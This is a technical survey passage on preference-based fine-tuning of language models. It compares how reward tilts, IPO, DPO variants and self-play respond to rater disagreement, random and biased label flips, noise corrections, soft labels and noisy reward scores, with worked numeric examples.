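When raters differ, comparisons may not reveal strength of preference at all. Suppose a third of raters value y above y′ by 4 units, the rest value y′ above y by 1.05 units, and each chooses with a probability given by the logistic function. The overall win rate is 0.5, the same as if every rater were indifferent, so a single fitted reward gives the two responses equal scores in either case. Yet the average difference in value is 0.63 units in favour of y, compared with zero if every rater were indifferent.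 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* shows that examples like this exist for every nonlinear link between value and choice probability. It also lists richer data that can help, including two comparisons from each rater and the time a rater takes to decide.

The survey also reports how much average value each approach can lose in the worst case, measured as the best achievable average value divided by the policy's average value. Each rater values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k·(difference in value)), so raters with a larger k more reliably prefer the response they value more. For reward learning with no KL penalty, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k². For the self-play equilibrium it is about k/2, and no method that gets one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower ratio. This result supports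 self-play on average value, the standard its critics say it ignores. But it covers only worst cases for unregularized policies, so it doesn't rank the tilted distributions that developers train.

Bounded targets are easiest to justify when the scores come from few comparisons, because large score differences are then the least reliable. If the scores measure something meaningful in itself, such as the number of tests a program passes, converting them to win rates discards useful information.

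### When the choice makes no difference

If Bradley–Terry holds with finite rewards, the three aims agree on which response is best. *Preference learning made easy* proves that, without a KL penalty, maximizing any strictly increasing function of the win probability has the same solutions for every comparison policy. These solutions are the policies that produce only the highest-reward responses. Unregularized self-play also leads to these policies. When β is very large, both tilts return the reference policy.

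Between these extremes, the two tilts nearly coincide, apart from the factor of four in β, if all reward differences are small. They also coincide on any single prompt with only two responses, after adjusting β. In that case, the win-rate gap is P − 1/2 for any μ, and the reward gap is log(P/(1 − P)), so the tilts match at the same β only when P = 1/2. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* finds a similar mismatch between online DPO and online IPO, which share no fixed point on two-response problems unless the responses are equally preferred.

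Adjusting β can't remove the difference across many prompts. Suppose raters prefer the better of two responses with probability 0.6 on one prompt and 0.95 on another. The reward gaps are 0.41 and 2.94, a ratio of 7.3, while the win-rate gaps are 0.1 and 0.45, a ratio of 4.5. Both prompts share one β, so a larger share of the movement away from the reference occurs on close calls under IPO than under the reward tilt.

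Some evidence suggests that the choice between average win rate and equilibrium matters little for picking good answers. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) selects among sampled responses without further training. When both methods used the same preference model, choosing the response with the highest average win rate came close to equilibrium selection on all three datasets. In a separate test with 128 candidates per prompt, equilibrium selection had an expected win rate of 68.0% against the human-preferred response, compared with 64.0% for selection by a Bradley–Terry reward model. This second comparison changes both the judging model and the target, so the four-point difference may come from more accurate judgments rather than from the equilibrium.

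## What wrong labels do to each learned distribution

So far, we have treated every verdict as a fair sample of what raters prefer. Real datasets also contain mistakes, and *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the causes. More data doesn't remove errors that change the average target for a pair.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use a simple model in which each verdict flips with the same probability ε, below one half, whatever the two responses are. If y really beats y′ with probability P, the data show it winning with probability

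P_ε = (1 − ε)·P + ε·(1 − P) = (1 − 2ε)·P + ε.

Subtracting 1/2 gives P_ε − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)·(P − 1/2). At ε = 0.1, every preference probability moves 20% closer to 1/2, and no majority preference reverses.

### Random flips under each target

IPO fits averages of centred verdicts, so all its gaps shrink by the factor 1 − 2ε. Training on flipped verdicts at β gives the same policy as training on correct ones at β/(1 − 2ε). A flip rate of 10% is equivalent to making β 25% larger, and a rate of 40% to making it five times as large. The loss leads to the same conclusion. With h measured from the correct winner to the loser, the average loss over flips is

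(1 − ε)·(β·h − 1/2)² + ε·(β·h + 1/2)² = (1 − 2ε)·(β·h − 1/2)² + 2ε·(β·h)² + a constant,

so random flips act as an extra penalty on the size of every gap.

In self-play, flipped labels affect the policy through the preference model, which learns P_ε instead of P. The two players' win rates still add up to 1, as in Munos and colleagues' game. Averaging the formula for P_ε over both players' responses shows that each policy's margin over any rival is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the best worst case, so the unregularized equilibrium stays the same, even when preferences are cyclic. But flips make each round's update smaller, again as if β were β/(1 − 2ε).

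Label flips do move the equilibrium when the KL penalty is permanent, as in INPO. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better options but don't always choose the best. Flips shrink the differences between win rates but don't change the penalty, so the equilibrium moves to the one that correct labels would give with a penalty coefficient of β/(1 − 2ε).

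Reward models respond less evenly because they fit log-odds. A small reward difference is multiplied by about 1 − 2ε, as in IPO. But however large the true difference is, the log-odds after flipping can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 at ε = 0.1. In the toy case, where A, B and C have rewards 4, 1 and 0, the log-odds fall from 3 to 1.83 for A against B, from 1 to 0.78 for B against C, and from 4 to 2.05 for A against C. Because 1.83 and 0.78 add up to 2.61, not 2.05, no set of rewards matches all three pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model is no longer exact, as it was for the correct verdicts.

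With unlimited data and equally common pairs, the best fit gives A, B and C rewards of 2.31, 0.67 and 0. It predicts that A beats C with probability 0.910, compared with 0.886 in the flipped data, and that A beats B with probability 0.838, compared with 0.862. Because no set of rewards matches all the flipped probabilities exactly, the best fit also depends on how often each pair occurs.

| Aim, with a uniform reference | β | A, B, C with correct verdicts | A, B, C with 10% flipped |
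|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt by reward | 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.774, 0.150, 0.077 |
| Tilt by win rate (IPO) | 0.137 | 0.927, 0.056, 0.017 | 0.872, 0.092, 0.036 |
| Self-play with a permanent pull | 0.137 | 0.937, 0.036, 0.027 | 0.884, 0.067, 0.049 |
| Self-play without that pull | any | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The reward tilt changes most because it relies on near-certain preferences, which flipped labels obscure. The responses keep the same order in every row because flips can't reorder win rates against a fixed μ, and a fitted reward model ranks responses by those win rates.

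A smaller β corrects much of the error. IPO at β = 0.110 recovers the correct distribution exactly, and the reward tilt at β = 0.577 comes close, with 0.929, 0.054 and 0.017. The reward tilt is harder to correct across prompts. In the earlier pair of prompts, raters prefer the better response with probabilities 0.6 and 0.95. After 10% of labels are flipped, the win-rate gaps on both prompts keep 80% of their size. The reward gap keeps 80% on the first prompt but only 62% on the second, so no single β restores both reward gaps.

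A different kind of noise reverses this advantage. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) also models uncertain raters, for whom y beats y′ with probability σ((r(y) − r(y′))/ω). A larger ω moves every such probability closer to 1/2. The verdicts still follow Bradley–Terry with every reward divided by ω, so using β/ω in place of β makes the reward tilt exactly right. But IPO's gaps shrink unevenly. In the toy case with ω = 2, the gap between A and B keeps 77% of its size and the gap between B and C keeps 63%.

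### Errors that depend on the responses

Some labeling biases average out to random flips. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate in each direction, for instance 5% when the better answer is shown first and 15% when it is shown second. If the order of presentation is random, the two rates average to an ordinary flip rate of 10%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that two flip rates reduce to one in this way for losses that depend on the difference between two scores, including IPO's.

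Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't remove a bias that depends on their content. Suppose a short answer beats a long one with probability 0.6 on merit, but in 30% of comparisons raters pick the longer answer regardless of merit. The short answer's recorded win rate falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. IPO's gap in favour of the short answer goes from 0.1 to −0.08, and the fitted reward difference goes from 0.41 to −0.32. Unregularized self-play switches from always giving the short answer to always giving the long one. The bias changed only 18% of the verdicts, and random flips at that rate would have left the short answer ahead, with a win rate of 0.564.

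A bias can also leave no trace in the fit. If raters treat C as though its length were worth an extra 1.5 units of reward, their verdicts follow Bradley–Terry exactly with rewards of 4, 1 and 1.5. The reward model fits perfectly, and C now beats B 62% of the time. Only information from outside the comparisons could reveal the error. (Fisch and colleagues tested length-biased data directly, and a later section covers their experiment.)

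Errors that fall mostly on one response can change the ranking, even if they never outnumber correct verdicts on any pair. Suppose A is a technical answer, and raters reverse 45% of the verdicts that involve it. A still beats B with probability 0.545 and C with probability 0.548, but B beats C with probability 0.731. Against a uniform μ, B's win rate is 0.562 and A's is 0.531, so IPO and the fitted reward model both put B first. Unregularized self-play still ends up always choosing A, because it picks a response that beats every other, however narrowly. The other two methods also depend on the size of each majority.

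### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues remove the effect of random flips by subtracting part of the loss for the opposite verdict. Write z for β·h, measured from the recorded winner to the recorded loser, and ℓ(z) for the original loss. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) − ε·ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct verdicts. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to DPO, under the name robust DPO or rDPO, and point out that it also works for IPO. With ℓ(z) = (z − 1/2)², expanding the squares gives

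(z − 1/(2·(1 − 2ε)))² + a constant.

The target for each record rises from 0.5 to 0.625 at a flip rate ε of 10%, and to 2.5 at 40%. Ordinary IPO gives the same policy if β is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The correction for IPO is therefore equivalent to lowering β, and developers who choose β by testing on reliable data may already have made it without knowing ε.

Correcting the targets for wrong labels increases their variance. A corrected target is ±1/(2·(1 − 2ε)), so its variance for a pair with true preference P is 1/(4·(1 − 2ε)²) − (P − 1/2)². For B against C, this is 0.197 with correct verdicts, 0.337 at a flip rate of 10% and 6.20 at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for rDPO that grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. By that bound, reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times as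 many at 10% and 25 times at 40%.

rDPO has another weakness that its squared-loss counterpart lacks. In DPO, the weight of a record in the gradient falls towards zero once the policy agrees strongly with the verdict. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to that weight, which is 0.125 at 10% and 2 at 40%, so the push never stops. If each pair has one verdict and the network can fit every record separately, the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. The corrected squared loss has a finite target, although at high flip rates the target is large.

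Label smoothing, a common alternative, changes the minus sign in the correction to a plus. Its loss is (1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z), and the DPO version is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. For the squared loss, smoothing lowers the target from 1/2 to (1 − 2ε)/2. This is the wrong direction, because flips have already shrunk every gap by a factor of 1 − 2ε and smoothing shrinks it by the same factor again. In the toy case at ε = 0.1, IPO's distribution becomes 0.804, 0.133 and 0.062, which is further from the correct one than with no adjustment.

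Smoothing helps with a different problem, DPO's overfitting to pairs that were labeled only once. With ε = 0.1, the fitted reward gap for such a pair levels off at log 9, or about 2.20, instead of growing without limit.

Another option is to leave the recorded verdicts unchanged and account for flips in the model's prediction, fitting (1 − ε)·σ(z) + ε·σ(−z) to the verdicts by maximum likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues object that the resulting loss is a biased estimate of the DPO loss. But Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that, despite this bias, the loss has the same minimizer as on correct data if the flip rates are accurate.

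Some losses need no estimate of ε. If ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, the loss on flipped data is 1 − 2ε times the loss on correct data plus a constant, so the minimizer is the same. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* bases its method on such losses. The function σ(−z) is one example, but the squared loss isn't, because of the extra penalty 2ε·z² derived above. The drawback of σ(−z) is that it preserves the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference, because any preference above one half, even 0.51, pushes the gap for that pair towards infinity.

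### What theory guarantees under noise

Im and Li bound the share of new pairs that a trained policy ranks wrongly, for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Their analysis covers a limited number of training steps, not training to convergence, and assumes that the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each preferred answer. When the clusters are tight and well separated, the error stays near zero until ε is within order √(log N/N) of one half, where N is the number of comparisons. For looser clusters, the required number of comparisons grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², up to logarithmic factors.

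The prediction was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on statements about an AI system's dispositions, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the topic whose two clusters were further apart.

Ranking accuracy is a weak test, however, because it depends only on the sign of each gap. With 10% flips, all three toy distributions with a KL penalty still rank every pair correctly, although A's probability under the reward tilt falls from 0.936 to 0.774. A policy can rank every pair correctly and still be much closer to the reference than its developers intended.

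Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, bound the loss of reward itself. Their method also uses a squared error and multiplies each label by 1/(1 − 2ε). Unlike IPO, it compares the label with a predicted win probability instead of the log-ratio gap, so one record can contribute only a limited amount to the uncorrected loss. It also penalizes the policy more heavily than KL does for making rare responses common. The bound on lost reward is proportional to

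(1/(1 − 2ε))·√(log(number of candidate policies)/n) + √α,

where n is the number of comparisons and α is the share of verdicts that come from an arbitrary, unknown source. The length bias in the earlier example is of this kind, with α = 0.3. More comparisons shrink the term for random flips but not the term for α. The multiplier in front grows exponentially with the range of rewards and is about 3,000 for a range of 4 before other factors, so the bound shows how errors scale but not how large they are.

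The flips in this analysis can be deliberate, as in randomized response, a standard privacy technique that reverses some answers so that no recorded verdict reveals for certain what the rater thought. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) reports that randomized response achieves the best possible worst-case rate for a given level of privacy, and that the same results hold for accidental random flips. If the arbitrary errors enter after the deliberate flips, the correction magnifies them too, and Zhou and colleagues' last term becomes √(α/(1 − 2ε)). Because these are upper bounds, they suggest but don't prove that the order of the flips and errors matters.

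For preferences that don't follow Bradley–Terry, Zhou and colleagues first fit a preference model to the rescaled labels and then train the policy by self-play. They obtain a similar bound on the distance from equilibrium, but under stricter conditions on which responses the data cover. Random flips don't change the unregularized equilibrium, so it doesn't need the rescaling, but the size of each regularized update depends on the rescaling.

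### Experiments with injected flips

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 preference pairs. A sentiment classifier provided both the original labels and the final scores. DPO trained on the correct labels scored 0.99. After 1,000 steps on the flipped labels, rDPO also scored 0.99, while DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. They didn't test the corrected IPO loss, so we can't tell whether IPO's low score comes from the squared loss or only from a β that was five times too large for the noise.

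*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also flipped labels at random and compared each policy with DPO trained on correct labels. DPO's win rate against that baseline fell from 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped to 34.5% with 30% flipped. The average win rates across flip rates were 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for cDPO. The derivation predicts this order, including the worse performance of cDPO, which smooths the labels, than of standard DPO.

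The ranking of the methods changes when the chance of a flip depends on the pair. Xu and colleagues simulated errors with a logistic model of features such as the two answers' lengths, and reversed every pair whose predicted chance of being mislabelled was high enough. For Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of pairs flipped, rDPO identified the preferred response in 64.0% of test pairs, slightly below DPO at 65.0% and cDPO at 65.7%. With Pythia-1B, a smaller model, rDPO fell to 47.7%, below chance. The 40% flip rate doesn't apply to any individual pair in this experiment, because each pair is either certainly reversed or certainly intact. rDPO scales up every target, so it magnifies the wrong ones as much as the right ones.

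Xu and colleagues' method estimates a flip probability for each pair while it trains the policy, and reverses the direction of training on pairs where that probability exceeds one half. It reached 78.9% on the Llama test. The simulation favours this method because length features helped generate the flips and the method used the same features to find them.

The data can't provide such estimates without further assumptions. A recorded preference of 0.58 could come from a true preference of 0.6 with 10% of labels flipped, or from a true preference of 0.9 with 40% flipped. Xu and colleagues' features also don't depend on which response is longer, so they can represent raters who make more mistakes on long texts, but not raters who favour long answers.

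### Disagreement is not error

Published noise rates often count ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. *ROPO* (2024) defines noise this way and cites studies that found 20–40% noise in preference data from people and from language models. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25–30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. When Chowdhury and colleagues tried correction rates from 0.1 to 0.4 on that data, 0.1 worked best, but this doesn't establish the true error rate because they measured performance by agreement with other labels from the same dataset.

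A dataset can appear to have a high noise rate even if none of its labels are mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sampled 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend it studied still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. In the toy case, 11% of verdicts go against the response with the higher reward even when all verdicts are correct, and flipping 10% of all verdicts raises that share to 19%.

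Azar and colleagues define P over a random choice of rater, so disagreement between raters is part of what IPO is supposed to fit. If 70 of 100 raters sincerely prefer y, the other 30 labels are also correct. A developer who mistakes those 30 for errors and corrects for a 30% flip rate gets a win rate of (0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 1, as if every rater preferred y. This raises IPO's gap between the two responses from 0.2 to 0.5 and the implied reward difference from 0.85 to infinity.

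One verdict per rater can't show whether a 70 to 30 split comes from sincere disagreement or from raters who share a preference but each make a mistake 30% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters would agree 58% of the time in both cases. Asking each rater twice helps distinguish them, because sincere raters would repeat their answers, while independent mistakes would make each rater contradict their first answer 42% of the time. Repetition can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding or a steady preference for longer responses, so those need a check against something other than raters' verdicts.

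The distinction matters most when the minority is an identifiable group, as in the data that Ramesh and colleagues study. In ordinary IPO, the minority's labels at least reduce the gap, but a noise correction that treats them as flipped removes that influence.

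## What random error in the target does

Binary preference labels vary widely even when no rater makes a mistake. If y beats y′ with probability P, the target is +1/2 or −1/2, with a mean of P − 1/2 and a variance of P(1 − P). At P = 0.6, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.49. The average of n labels for the same pair has a standard error of 0.49/√n, so it takes about 24 labels to reduce the standard error to the size of the mean. It takes 99 at P = 0.55, and one is enough at P = 0.95.

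With unlimited data, random error that averages to zero raises the loss without changing its minimizer, as the decomposition of the squared loss showed. But real datasets are finite, and some methods transform or select noisy values before fitting them, so this error can still change the learned policy.

### How much each target scatters

The table compares targets for B against C in the toy case with rewards 4, 1 and 0 and a uniform μ.

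| Target for B against C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.231 | 0.443 |
| Average of ten verdicts | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| Win-rate difference, four separate opponents for each response | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Win-rate difference, the same four opponents for both | 0.164 | 0.048 |
| Exact P(B beats C) − 1/2 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Reward-score difference | 1 | 0 |

The win-rate rows assume an exact preference model, so all their scatter comes from the choice of opponents. Using the same opponents for B and C reduces the scatter in the difference between their estimated win rates. A beats both almost every time, so drawing A as an opponent lowers both estimates, and most of the effect cancels in the difference. SPPO gets much of this benefit because it compares its five samples with one another.

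Using the exact P as the target removes the scatter without changing the minimizer. In practice a preference model estimates P, and repeating the query does not change its error δ. The squared error is then δ², compared with an expected P(1 − P)/n for the average of n verdicts. At P = 0.6, a model that is off by 0.1 is as accurate as the average of 24 verdicts on that pair, which is an improvement if the dataset has only one verdict for it. But independent scatter also cancels across similar pairs, whereas a preference model may make the same mistake on all of them.

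A reward model gives a response the same score on every run, so its errors are fixed too. But a judge model that samples its ratings adds random error. If each rating has standard deviation τ, the difference between two independent ratings has standard deviation √2·τ, and averaging n ratings per response divides this by √n.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the noise in the estimated win rate matters by estimating it from K = 2 responses instead of 5. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.26% with K = 2 and 28.53% with K = 5, and they concluded that SPPO is robust to this noise. The test is weaker than it looks because both versions chose the winner and loser from five responses, and changing K also changes the effective β.

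### Soft labels

A soft label gives a pair of responses a probability p̂ instead of a binary label. Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, define p̂ as an estimate of P, either the share of M raters who prefer the first response or a probability from an AI rater. Their experiments use PaLM 2-L as the rater. They compare the probabilities it assigns to naming the first or the second response as better, and average over both orders of presentation to reduce position bias.

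The soft-label version of IPO, called conservative IPO or cIPO, fits β·h to p̂ − 1/2, as online IPO does with a preference model's probabilities. (The published losses multiply h by β and still compare it with 1/(2β), so their values of β don't carry over directly to Azar and colleagues' form.)

Furuta and colleagues propose a different use of p̂. They replace each response's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of both likelihoods, which multiplies the log-ratio gap by 2p̂ − 1. In DPO this gives the loss −log σ((2p̂ − 1)·β·h). Their version of IPO, GIPO, minimizes

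(2p̂ − 1)²·(β·h − 1/2)²,

where p̂ is at least 1/2 because y is always the response the rater favours. Literal substitution into IPO would multiply h by 2p̂ − 1 and leave the target alone, so near-ties would need enormous gaps. The published loss scales the target by the same factor and avoids this.

GIPO therefore changes the weight of a pair and keeps its target at 1/2. For an isolated pair, it learns the same gap at p̂ = 0.55 as at p̂ = 0.95. The weights matter only when pairs share parameters. Suppose a single feature, such as citing a source, separates the responses in every pair. In half the pairs, the rater has a 0.95 probability of preferring the answer with a source, and in the other half, a 0.55 probability of preferring the answer without one. The average target is (0.45 − 0.05)/2 = 0.2, which both cIPO and a large sample of verdicts recover. Rounding each probability to a verdict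 gives an average of 0. GIPO weights the two groups by 0.81 and 0.01 and fits 0.488, close to the 0.5 it would fit from the first group alone.

In experiments with PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model, GIPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L's responses was 1.5 to 6.9 percentage points higher than IPO's on all six datasets. The methods that use the soft target itself did less well. cIPO beat IPO on only two of the six datasets, and cDPO, which fits σ(β·h) to p̂, did worse than DPO on five, once by 16 points.

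These results don't measure the benefit of removing scatter, because the binary labels had none. To compare the methods fairly, Furuta and colleagues derived those labels from p̂, so the label for a pair always agrees with the rater's favourite. The labels' mean is 1/2 instead of p̂ − 1/2, so the experiments compare large gaps with calibrated ones. GIPO also used half the β of IPO and cIPO, each setting had one seed, and PaLM 2-L supplied both the labels and the final judgments.

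Large gaps had an advantage in this setting because the models always generated the most probable next token. If the reference policy's most probable answer is poor, a small tilt can make better answers more likely without making any of them the most probable. Furuta and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has 100 actions and a data distribution with two peaks, one at low rewards. cDPO reproduced the preferences accurately but kept its highest peak in the low-reward region, while DPO and the geometric version moved probability to high rewards. They call this a mismatch between preference modelling and text generation. A smaller β would also address it, without changing the labels.

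Lower variance would have helped little on the relabelled existing datasets, because the AI rater's probabilities were mostly between 0.95 and 1. Getting many labels between 0.7 and 0.9 required building more closely matched pairs, partly from PaLM 2-L's own responses.

### When the model fits single labels exactly

Suppose raters prefer the first of two responses with probability 0.6, and the reference policy is uniform. At β = 0.1, IPO with unlimited verdicts gives the first response a probability of 0.731. If the dataset has only one verdict and the network fits it exactly, the probability is 0.993 when the verdict favours the first response and 0.007 when it favours the second. The average over verdicts is 0.599, so the policy chooses the better response less often than the 0.731 it would reach with unlimited verdicts. It also moves much further from the reference, with a KL divergence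 of 0.65 nats instead of 0.11. After the KL penalty, the exact fit is worse on average than no training.

The harm from random error depends on β. At β = 1, the average probability is 0.524 with one verdict and 0.525 with unlimited verdicts, because the exponential is nearly linear over such small gaps. A small β magnifies the random variation in individual labels as well as the preferences.

Exact fitting is worse under DPO, because its gap on a pair grows without limit at every β when all the verdicts favor the same response. Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which every response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter. They prove that, for such a dataset, DPO's minimizers include policies that give almost no probability to any winner in the dataset, provided the losers' probabilities go to zero.

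Real networks share parameters between pairs, which averages out some of the scatter. In a linear regression with n records and d independent features, labels with variance v add about v·d/n to the mean squared error of the fitted gaps on the training pairs. If P is 0.6 for every pair, a binary label has variance 0.24, so 60,000 records and 1,000 features give a mean squared error of about 0.24/60 = 0.004. The typical error is then 0.063, smaller than the preference of 0.1. With as many features as records, the typical error is the full 0.49 again. Gao and colleagues use the same linear case to illustrate that REBEL's regression error shrinks at a rate of d/n. If the scores are noiseless and linear in the features, the fit is exact once the pairs span every feature direction.

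Nobody knows the effective d of a large language model during fine-tuning. After a single pass at a low learning rate, the model is still far from fitting most labels. Many passes over a fixed dataset bring it closer to fitting each label separately.

### The log-odds of a vote share

Averaging votes before the fit reduces random error in the target, but whether the averaged target is biased depends on its scale. The share of raters who prefer y is an unbiased estimate of P, so the share minus 1/2 is a valid target for any number of raters. Under Bradley–Terry, reward differences are log-odds, and the log-odds of the share are a biased estimate of the true log-odds.

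If a response wins each vote with probability P = 0.9, the true score difference is log 9, or 2.20. With ten votes, it has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of winning them all, which makes the estimated difference infinite. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the estimate finite. A unanimous win then gives log 21, or 3.04, and the average estimate is 2.06.

With more votes, and apart from the rare unanimous samples, the bias is approximately

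(2P − 1)/(2n·P(1 − P)).

At P = 0.9 and n = 100, the bias is 0.04. It is positive when P is above one half and negative when P is below, so on average the transformation exaggerates preferences in both directions. This happens because the log-odds function is curved. Near P = 0.9, an extra vote for the favourite raises the log-odds by more than a missing vote lowers them.

A reward model uses the same parameters to score every pair, so a few unanimous votes rarely produce an extreme score. This protection weakens as the model becomes flexible enough to fit each pair separately, and regularization has to replace it.

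### Keeping the best and worst of several responses

Several methods generate a few responses and train only on the ones with the highest and lowest estimates. This favours responses whose errors happen to be large.

Suppose five responses are equally good and a judge settles each of the ten comparisons between them by a fair coin flip. Each response has an expected win rate of 50%. But the response with the most wins will win 3.29 of its four comparisons on average, an apparent win rate of 82%. By symmetry, the response with the fewest wins has an average win rate of 18%. A method that fits the difference between these two win rates therefore trains the policy towards an average gap of 0.64, when the correct gap is zero.

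Continuous scores behave the same way. With five equally good responses and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the highest score overstates its response's quality by 1.16σ on average, and the lowest understates its response's quality by the same amount. When true quality also varies between responses, with standard deviation s, error accounts for σ²/(s² + σ²) of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If s and σ are equal, half the gap is error. Generating more responses widens the gap but doesn't change this share.

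SPPO calculates its targets from the same comparisons that select the winner and loser, although the shrinkage from self-comparison offsets some of the exaggeration. REBEL's best-of-five version also uses the same reward scores for selection and for targets. Gao and colleagues report that choosing extremes helped in their experiments, so the benefit can outweigh the harm from exaggerated targets.

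A developer could remove the bias from sampling by choosing the two responses with one set of opponents and then estimating their win rates against a new set. The preference model's own errors would remain, because the model would make the same errors in both steps. Removing those would require a second model with independent errors, or a human check of the selected pairs.

### Exponentiating noisy scores

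A policy can be biased towards overrated responses even if it fits every target and nobody selects the extremes. The tilted distribution depends exponentially on scores, so an overrated response gains more probability than an equally underrated one loses.

Write the score of y as r(y) + e(y), where the error e is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, independent across responses and independent of r. Suppose there are many responses of every quality, so that averages over them are accurate. Each response's weight in the tilted distribution is then

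π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp(e(y)/β).

Under the reference policy, the density of e is proportional to exp(−e²/(2σ²)). Multiplying by exp(e/β) and completing the square gives

exp(−(e − σ²/β)²/(2σ²))·exp(σ²/(2β²)).

Under the trained policy, e therefore still has standard deviation σ, but its mean is σ²/β, so a typical response from this policy is overrated by that amount. The second factor multiplies the normalizing constant, so it adds σ²/(2β²) to log Z.

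The KL divergence from the reference is the average of (r + e)/β under the policy, minus log Z. The errors add σ²/β² to the average and σ²/(2β²) to log Z, so the divergence rises by σ²/(2β²) nats. Expected true reward does not change, because the errors are independent of r.

| Error | Average overrating | Probability on overrated responses | KL spent on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = β/2 | 0.25β (0.5σ) | 69% | 0.125 nats |
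| σ = β | β (1σ) | 84% | 0.5 nats |
| σ = 2β | 4β (2σ) | 98% | 2 nats |

At σ = β, a response whose error is one standard deviation above zero gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an equally good response one standard deviation below zero. At σ = 2β the factor is 55. The policy also becomes less varied, since the chance that two samples are the same response rises by a factor of exp(σ²/β²), which is 2.7 at σ = β and 55 at σ = 2β. The formula requires many responses. With 20, the largest error is about 1.9σ on average, so the policy's samples can't be overrated by 2σ on average.

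Random error lowers the regularized objective by σ²/(2β) when the objective is computed with the true scores, but it raises the optimizer's own estimate by the same amount. That estimate is the maximum of the objective, β·log Z, which *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as the value of a state. A developer who monitors the objective with the noisy scores will therefore see improvement where the policy has got worse.

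If true rewards are also Gaussian, with standard deviation s under the reference policy, the correct tilt improves the objective by s²/(2β) and the noisy tilt by (s² − σ²)/(2β). The noisy tilt is no better than the reference policy when σ equals s, and worse when σ is larger. Multiplying each score by s²/(s² + σ²) recovers half the lost improvement at σ = s. This is equivalent to multiplying β by 1 + σ²/s², so independent errors in the scores call for a larger β. Random flips call for a smaller β because they shrink the gaps.

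The calculation assumes that errors are independent of the true reward, but some reward models already shrink their scores. An ideal regularized model predicts the average reward given the available information, so its errors are instead uncorrelated with its predictions. Favouring high predictions then doesn't favour overrated responses. Real reward models have to be tested to see how close they come to this ideal, and scores calibrated on one policy's responses may be miscalibrated on another's.

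The problem is more serious when the errors are large relative to β. With Mao and colleagues' normalized scores and β = 0.05, an error of half a standard deviation would be 10β and would account for 50 nats of the exact tilt's KL divergence. Estimated win rates have errors of at most 1, so no single error can multiply a response's weight by more than e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a win-rate error of 0.1 already corresponds to σ = β.

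Errors of unequal size also move probability between groups of responses. A group whose scores have error σ gets exp(σ²/(2β²)) times its correct total weight. Suppose a reward model scores short answers with an error of β and long answers with an error of 2β, and the two groups are equally good and equally common. The long answers get e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times the weight of the short ones, or 82% of the probability. They would still get half the probability if they were worse by 1.5β. The scores are right on average for both groups, so checking average scores wouldn't reveal the cause. Subtracting σ²/(2β) from each score corrects the balance between groups if the developer can estimate σ. Averaging n reward models with independent errors divides σ² by n, but it doesn't reduce errors that the models share.

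### Fresh and repeated errors over several rounds

In iterative training the log-ratios add up from round to round. After T exact rounds with scores r + e_t, the policy is proportional to

π₀(y)·exp((T·r(y) + e₁(y) + … + e_T(y))/β).

If the errors are independent across rounds, their sum after T rounds has standard deviation √T·σ, while the reward term grows by a factor of T. The noise therefore shrinks relative to the signal by a factor of √T, but the KL it adds still grows in proportion to T. If the same reward model repeats the same error e every round, the sum is T·e and the ratio of noise to signal stays the same. After three rounds at σ = β, independent errors have added 1.5 nats of KL and repeated errors 4.5.

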